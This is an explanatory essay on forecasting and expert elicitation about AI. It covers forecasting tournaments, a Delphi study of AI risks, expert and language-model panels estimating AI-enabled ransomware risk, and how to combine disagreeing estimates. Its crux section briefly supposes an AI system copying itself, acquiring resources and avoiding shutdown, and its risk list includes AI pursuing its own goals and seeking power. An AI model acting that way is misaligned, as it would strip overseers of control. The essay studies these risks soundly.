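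Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. One reason may be that the experts were further off on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the true price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because they expected faster progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for green technology.

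Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm either.

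An analyst can score a trend line alongside the panel, as if it were another expert. If the trend line beats nearly everyone, people may score well on the questions by expecting little to change. That habit would be a serious handicap in estimating the effects of a technology that may break with past trends.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

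One explanation is that skill at short-range forecasting is unrelated to skill at judging risks decades away. Predicting next year's hydrogen price mostly requires knowing the recent trend, while estimating the risk of extinction from AI requires judging arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

The other explanation is that the data were too limited to reveal a connection. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and concern about AI is 0.2, but half of the variation in people's measured accuracy is luck. The expected measured correlation is then 0.14, and a study of this size would miss it about half the time. The questions also ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, so someone who understood AI unusually well had few chances to show it.

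The second explanation is enough to account for the result, so the tournament doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant. The result does make a strong connection unlikely, because a true correlation of 0.5 would probably have shown up despite the noise. For now, a client can't use these accuracy scores to choose between a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10%. Even a clear correlation would show only what accurate short-range forecasters believe, and they could still be wrong about the long term.

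The 2025 survey had a similar result. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### More recent forecasts

Forecasters commonly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, with the superforecasters off by the most.

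The 421 people in the 2025 survey did better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath's main set was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right about a test of AI research tasks, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, forecasting 62% when the best model reached 82%. Most of them had volunteered after seeing the survey on social media or in a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030. Their accuracy may therefore reflect a belief in fast progress that happened to be right for 2025.

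The forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that errors in the benchmark had held scores down. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models' ability well and been marked wrong because of faulty tests.

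The forecasters who did well on benchmarks still underestimated revenue by about half. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. A panel estimating AI's economic effects should therefore get calibration questions about money as well as benchmarks.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has fewer results so far. In late 2025, its median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon beat the 2026 forecast, scoring 33%. The 2026 question stays open until the end of the year, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the final figure will be at least 33%.

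This result is some evidence that the experts were too cautious, but it's a poor measure of how far off they were. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The median forecast was equivalent to solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in general would have about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher.

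In spring 2026 the panel also forecast time horizons as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One model had already reached that limit, so these forecasts may be hard to score precisely.

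### The classical model and AI

No published study appears to have used the full classical model on a question about AI. The closest is *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), which weighted cybersecurity experts by their answers to general questions about the field, such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year.

As a substitute for calibration, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's consensus also gave wider ranges. This can reveal an expert who confidently disagrees with the group, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole group shares. It would also penalise an expert who confidently disagreed and was right. The paper states that the check does not measure calibration against the truth.

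The format of many AI questions is another obstacle. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that the evidence for performance weighting comes from experts estimating quantities, not the probabilities of single events. Clients often want the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a single event. For cyberattacks, an analyst can avoid this problem by asking experts for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of annual damage in dollars.

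Analysts can also choose from ready-made questions. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people predict benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Participants can skip questions, which suits a public survey. An analyst using the classical model would need every expert to answer the same questions, because an expert who skipped the hard ones could earn a higher weight than someone who tried them all.

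## Expert panels on AI capabilities, governance and catastrophic risk

Expert panels have judged what AI can already do, how companies and governments should behave, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Most of these panels have had no calibration questions, so their organisers have relied on careful wording, repeated rounds and the choice of experts.

Even expert judgments of what AI can do now can be hard to check. In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked 11 computer scientists which questions in its test of adult skills AI could answer. It repeated the exercise in 2021, and the experts' estimate of the share of literacy questions AI could answer rose from about 55% to about 80%. The OECD told the experts to count a question as answerable if a team could get AI to answer it with existing techniques, a year of work and up to $1 million, so checking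 a rating would have meant building the system. In 2025 the OECD published five-level scales for nine human abilities, such as language and problem solving, and placed leading systems mostly at levels 2 and 3. Policymakers can follow such scales more easily than test scores, but the ratings go out of date whenever a better model appears.

Nobody can check opinions about governance in this way, because they concern what people should do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists how companies trying to build human-level AI ought to behave. Among the 51 who replied, average opinion favoured each of the 50 proposals, and 98% supported outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The results show which measures such specialists would welcome, but are little help in choosing between them, because respondents could support every measure without giving any up.

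### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts that covered both governance and catastrophic risk. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran three online rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The team divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

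For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Experts answered once assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. Between rounds, the organisers circulated the experts' anonymous comments and charts of their answers, with summaries by a language model.

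The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in the field | No new precautions | 95% interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
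| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without new precautions, the average was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with precautions, it was above 5% for all of them.

The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual opinions varied far more. The first row's interval, for an average of about 120 answers, implies that the answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. If 70% of the experts answered 5% and the other 30% answered 60%, the standard deviation would be about 25 points and the average would be 21.5%, but most of the panel would have given less than a quarter of that average. Averaging the probabilities is a reasonable way to combine them, but readers who see only the average may think that a typical expert gave that answer.

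In a Delphi study, how far experts change their answers after seeing one another's also matters. The paper doesn't compare the first and last rounds, but the organisers have published the data, so others could. Stable answers would prove little, because the survey form came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers and leaving them unchanged took no effort.

On governance, the panel gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within a point of the median and more than 60% (50%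 in the supplement) to be exactly on it. An item with a median of 5 on a five-point scale almost meets the second condition automatically, because at least half of its answers must be 5.

### Are 18 risks really above 10%?

The 18 risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between AI companies is mainly a cause of other harms on the list. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if all the catastrophes were the same event. The organisers warn that they didn't ask for a joint probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

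The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than the word suggests. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad values each life at $100,000, whereas American agencies use figures above $10 million. If losses add up over the five years, $20 billion a year worldwide would be enough, so slow, widespread losses could qualify without any single disaster. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased AI decisions below that amount.

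The organisers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. This left a gap in the scale, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion. An expert who expected $50 billion of damage had to choose between a level that was too low and one that was too high.

The five levels may also have drawn answers towards 20% each, through the partition dependence that Fox and Clemen found even among specialists. If experts gave a quarter of the weight to an equal split and the rest to their own beliefs, one who believes a catastrophe has a 7% chance would answer just over 10%, and one who thinks it impossible would answer 5%. The averages varied between risks and fell when experts assumed precautions, so the panel was not simply dividing its points equally, but the data do not show whether an equal split partly influenced the answers. A future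 study could give half the experts a scale that merges the two lowest levels, and see whether their probabilities of catastrophe rise.

As the organisers acknowledge, the people who volunteered for the panel may also have been more worried than other experts, especially about their own fields. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the panel came through a public form and professional networks, so the response rate for that group is unknown.

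One result is mild evidence against the worry that experts exaggerate risks in their own fields. All 272 experts also chose, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this vote but 20th in the severity ratings, which came only from people who claimed expertise in it. If specialists had exaggerated this risk, it should have ranked higher in the severity ratings than in the vote, although the two questions differed.

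The organisers say they used specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also say that the results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is weak support, because an order of magnitude either side of 10% spans 1% to 100%. The Metaculus question they cite also sets a much lower threshold for deaths. Their better defence is that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The study is therefore better evidence of what worries these specialists than of how likely any catastrophe is. The ranking is also imprecise, since the top five risks have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

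The effect of precautions is also uncertain. The organisers kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short and concede that experts may have imagined different policies. Every expert answered for both scenarios, so giving the same answer twice would have implied that precautions were useless. Some may have lowered their second answer just to avoid implying this.

### From a hacking test to a probability

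Other researchers have asked experts about single steps in a cyberattack instead of whole catastrophes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes a pilot study led by SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. In its scenario, a criminal gang gets into a large American company through a tailored email and then has to create and install malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had given the gang a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The SaferAI panel estimated how much a language model would raise that chance.

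The panel judged the language model by the hardest exercise it could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers ranked the exercises by how long the fastest human team took on each, and chose five with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the panel how likely the gang would be to succeed if that were the hardest exercise its model could solve.

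Nine experts attended a two-hour online session that followed the IDEA protocol. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each exercise, including five for discussion. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, and two others left halfway through, so only five people's answers remained for the harder exercises. The table shows each group's average after discussion for the first four exercises, with the number of experts in brackets.

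| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% (4) | 27% (3) |
| 42 minutes | 42% (4) | 28% (3) |
| 123 minutes | 39% (3) | 30% (2) |
| 244 minutes | 58% (3) | 33% (2) |

The researchers fitted a curve through the combined averages to convert a model's Cybench performance into a probability, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed. For the best models of late 2024, which could solve most exercises of up to about half an hour, the estimated probability was 30% to 35%. For a model able to solve the hardest exercises, it was 40% to 65%.

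Much of the uncertainty came from disagreement between the groups, so a curve through the middle represents neither group's view. Group A argued that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development is much messier than an isolated exercise, and that few criminals know how to get the most from a model.

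It is unclear whether discussion caused the split. The groups' private first estimates for the 42-minute exercise already averaged 43% and 27%, but each group had by then discussed the previous exercise. The sceptics may also have ended up in the same group by chance. Discussion helped at least one expert, who lowered an estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%.

Group A's average estimate fell slightly between the second and third exercises. This is odd, because a model that can solve the third, longer exercise can usually solve the second too, so it should be at least as useful to the gang. One expert explained that the third exercise was more tedious but needed less creativity. Human solving time is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model would help criminals. The exercises also came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pressure to raise their estimates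 each time.

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and its collaborators asked another nine experts about an entire ransomware campaign. The experts estimated ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, which came to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The quantities included the number of gangs, each gang's attempts per year, the chance of success at various stages and the size of the ransom.

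The experts gave ranges as well as best estimates, following *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The researchers fitted a distribution to each answer, simulated the whole campaign separately for each expert, and then combined the results.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, which have no upper limit, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew with AI ability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reproduces some of the panel's answers for the most capable AI. The final medians were 30 gangs making 400 attempts each, or 12,000 attempts a year, compared with 10 gangs making 200 each, or 2,000 a year, without AI. The first-round means, 52 gangs and 524 attempts, would give about 27,000. The choice between a mean and a median could therefore affect the result more than many of the experts' judgments do.

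The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their human panel covered only one of nine types of attack, because asking people for so many estimates is slow. To produce estimates for all nine, they used language models as simulated experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### Panels of language models

A Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in five minutes, for $1.69. In their method, language models play the facilitator and five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

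They began with questions whose answers they could check, hiding one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 missed by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points, while guessing the other systems' average score missed by 12 to 20. Memorized scores don't seem to explain the result. The models might have seen one benchmark in training, but they did much worse on it when asked to recall its scores without the other systems' results.

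When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the estimates became almost useless on two of the three benchmarks. This is partly reassuring, because a reliable estimator should get worse when it loses relevant evidence. But most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems are strong, which is a different skill from predicting what criminals will do with them. The test also had only one round, so it did not measure whether feedback between simulated experts helps. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

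Lorenz and Fritz then compared their panels with human ones. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's averages differed from group A's by 5 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 13, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. The researchers treat such agreement as supporting evidence rather than proof. Their caution is justified, because the humans and the models started from the same 25% baseline and read the same exercises. The models have also learned from what security specialists write, so they could share any mistaken beliefs the specialists have about how criminals work.

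On the ransomware questions, the models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their counts were not. With the most capable AI, GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 gangs making 310 attempts each, or about 8,400 attempts a year. Opus 4.1's panel estimated 175 gangs making 900 each, or about 158,000. The human medians gave 12,000. The SaferAI researchers had found that their simulated experts tended to estimate less harm than humans did, but Opus 4.1's total was higher than the humans', so an analyst can't adjust every model's estimates in the same direction.

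Having one model play five roles also adds little independent judgment. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Averaging the five characters' answers was then little better than asking one, because they agreed almost completely. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by first-round differences and disagreement between models rather than by the final spread.

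Feedback also made one error worse. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated how AI would change the $550,000. Four of the five characters on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The fifth character played by Opus 4.1 started correctly at $575,000 but cut its estimate to $275,000 after feedback showed it was an outlier. The same character played by GPT-5.1 inferred that the others had probably understood the question differently, and kept its answer. When the researchers reworded the question, every character started within 6% of $550,000.

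A panel of models can easily be rerun when new evidence appears, but its estimates may change too much. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation with GPT-5.1 and added measurements from after 2018, which showed that each ice sheet's contribution to sea level had stayed within about 0.2 millimetres of its earlier trend. That difference was less than the margin of error. With high warming, the panel's median estimate for the rise by 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The researchers don't claim that a change this large was justified. A fall of a fifth seems large for a few years of data consistent with no change in the trend.

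### Mistakes that could go unnoticed

Running a capable system on the test would reveal a wrong OECD rating, but the Delphi study's estimates could be badly wrong and still look reasonable in September 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the panel may still have been right, because the highest chance it gave any one risk of leading to catastrophe was 21.5%. Some of its criteria for catastrophe, such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust", are so vague that people could disagree about whether they had been met.

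The malware pilot revealed the disagreement between its groups partly by luck, because the organisers had split the experts only to keep the groups small. If all nine had talked together, they might have settled on one view and produced a much narrower range. Organisers of larger panels could split them deliberately and compare the results, but this comparison would not reveal an error in information given to every group, such as the pilot's 25% baseline.

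The ransomware estimates are easier to compare with events because they predict annual damage in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests reviewing any risk model that predicts a tenfold increase when recorded losses haven't changed. But a model could predict the total correctly through errors that cancel out, such as doubling the number of gangs and halving how often each succeeds. A company using that model to choose its defences would then prepare for the wrong problem.

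Human answers to the same question exposed the simulated experts' mistake about ransoms. An analyst using language models to assess a new type of attack would have no human answers for comparison. The $165,000 starting point appeared only in Opus 4.1's longer reasoning records, not in its written reasons. Comparing its answers with GPT-5.1's would not have exposed the error either, because most of the simulated experts on both models made it.

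## Persuasion tournaments and lasting disagreement

The experts in the malware pilot had only a few minutes to discuss each exercise, and their two groups might have agreed if they had talked for longer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with very different views of AI had four months to discuss them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and paid participants both for accuracy and for persuading one another.

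### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, though other accounts reverse the two figures. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts and wrote rationales alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later moved to mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons before its members gave their final answers.

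The table shows the final median probabilities for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the other group did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds during months of discussion, even among the most active participants.

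Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the explanation, but someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would also make forecasts like these. The superforecasters didn't change their views either, so any explanation based on bias has to account for both groups.

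Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One said that replies to a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted video calls to examine people's assumptions, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made everyone more stubborn. A reader of the report put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the superforecasters had fewer experts to argue with as the tournament went on.

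### Paying people to predict one another

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the most accurate forecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback comes so slowly. The tournament's organisers therefore also rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

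*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how the method works. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully and report what it finds, her best strategy is to do the same.

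The weakness is that people can also agree on an answer that took little research. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever of these answers they expect from one another, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her.

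This solution works only if forecasters believe that most of the other team is working hard. The prize depends on matching the other team's median, and one diligent person in a team of 50 hardly affects that median. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing people who care about their reputations and having outside judges rate the quality of their reasons.

A forecaster may also ignore good evidence because she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the person who finds it must also convince enough teammates to move the median.

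In a randomised experiment, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those whose rewards depended on the true outcomes, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. The experiment had to use questions whose answers soon became known, so it could not test whether the extra effort improves forecasts about the end of the century.

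When the participants belong to opposing camps, the method measures how well they understand the other camp. An expert who thinks extinction has a 20% chance, and who knows that the superforecasters disagree, can still predict their median of 0.38% exactly, but her accuracy is not evidence of whether they are right.

In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. This doesn't necessarily mean the lower estimates are more accurate, because people may tend to assume that others think as they do. If so, anyone with an unusually high estimate will predict others' forecasts badly, whether or not the estimate is correct.

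### A closer look at 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of these 11.

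An "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp and tried to summarise that person's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written exchanges became hostile.

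| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion accounted for little of the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

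The camps also disagreed about less extreme disasters. The concerned group's median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. So their disagreement was not just about whether a few people would survive.

The project makes it harder to attribute the original result to too little contact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. But the organisers had selected people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be the hardest to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

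### The search for cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about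 21.5.

Good cruxes are rare for a mathematical reason. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, and both think some alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the first would move to 40% and the second to 3%. If it doesn't, they would move to 15% and 0.5%. The gap between them would be 37 points in the first case and 14.5 in the second. Weighted by the chance of each case, the average gap is 19 points (0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 14.5), the same as today.

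Learning whether a crux event happens can narrow the gap between two people on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. If they agree, the average gap stays the same when the same person would be more worried whatever the answer, and grows when the answer could change which of them is more worried.

Suppose instead that the worried person gives the event a 40% chance and would move to 32% if it happened and 12% if it didn't, while the sceptic gives it a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. Their current estimates are still 20% and 1%. An outsider who gives the event a 25% chance would now expect the gap to shrink from 19 points to about 15. The most useful cruxes are therefore events to which the two sides give very different probabilities, and the 22 participants found few such events that would be settled before 2030.

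Economic growth from AI and progress in many of its capabilities were poor cruxes, although people often discuss them. The two camps also needed different evidence, so a study that settled a question for one would often not change the other's view. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

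Both camps would also learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind by trusted peers would suggest that new evidence had appeared.

### What divided the two sides

Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

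Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. However, the thousand-year question also covered halving the population and making the survivors miserable, so the broader definition may explain some of the agreement.

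The institute traces the rest of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

One reader of the institute's summary attributed this last difference to the positions themselves, since people who expect a break with history need a theory to explain it, while people who expect continuity can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That counts against the argument, but only modestly, because the sceptics had built their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and the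 Forecasting Research Institute later found that experts in the tournament were about as accurate on the questions that had resolved.

### An audience that changed its mind

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 changed their views much more, in about an hour. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A 35-minute conversation and audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event.

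The median's rise from 50% to 70% overstates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges on the answer form, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. The average rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

The study's design also made an increase more likely than in the institute's projects. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and heard one committed speaker. The moderator raised counterarguments, but nobody of equal standing defended the opposite view. Attendees answered again right after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and they had no reward for accuracy. The study had no comparison group, and Soares is one of its two authors.

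The attendees' familiarity with the subject helps explain why the results differ. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration had already thought through their views, and most of the sceptics had spent months on the subject in the tournament. A good presentation can evidently move newcomers, but it is unclear how long the change lasts or whether a speaker on the other side would have moved them back.

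### Consensus, averages and separate answers

An analyst still has to report something from a panel like these 22 people, whose camps disagree about which kinds of argument deserve weight. The analyst could seek a consensus by asking the panel what a rational impartial observer would believe, as in the Sheffield framework, or by trying to represent the whole scientific community, as the seismic committee did. But each camp would probably expect the observer to share its own standard.

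An analyst who averages the answers has to choose a formula, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of only 1.7%. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts to 1.7%.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Average of the two group medians | 10% |
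| Geometric mean of the medians' odds | 1.7% |
| Average of all 22 final estimates | 12% |
| Median of all 22 final estimates | 2.2% |

The median of the 22 participants' final forecasts is 2.2%, although none of them gave that figure. It is the midpoint between the highest forecast among the sceptics, 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the concerned group. If the sceptics had answered 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 0.17%. The ordinary average makes sense for a client who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which.

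The geometric mean has a different advantage. If both camps see the same new evidence and agree on how strongly it points to a catastrophe, the client gets the same answer whether the estimates are combined before or after the camps update. This isn't true of the ordinary average. If the evidence multiplied everyone's odds by ten, updating the 10% average would give 53%, but averaging the two camps' updated estimates would give 36%.

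David Keith, who had interviewed climate scientists with Granger Morgan, argued in 1996 that analysts should often not combine such answers, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. The institute's panel is an extreme example, because the organisers decided in advance to recruit 11 people from each camp. In his 2014 article, Morgan similarly advises against combining answers from experts who have different ideas of how the world works. He recommends running the analysis separately with each view to see whether the conclusion changes.

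Cooke argues for combining experts' answers because the analyst can test the result, and in his studies even equal weighting usually gave much better ranges than individual experts did. A client who receives 22 separate answers may also pick a favourite for no good reason. These arguments are strong where calibration questions exist but much weaker for AI catastrophe, because nobody has questions that could show which camp deserves more weight or whether the combined answer is any good.

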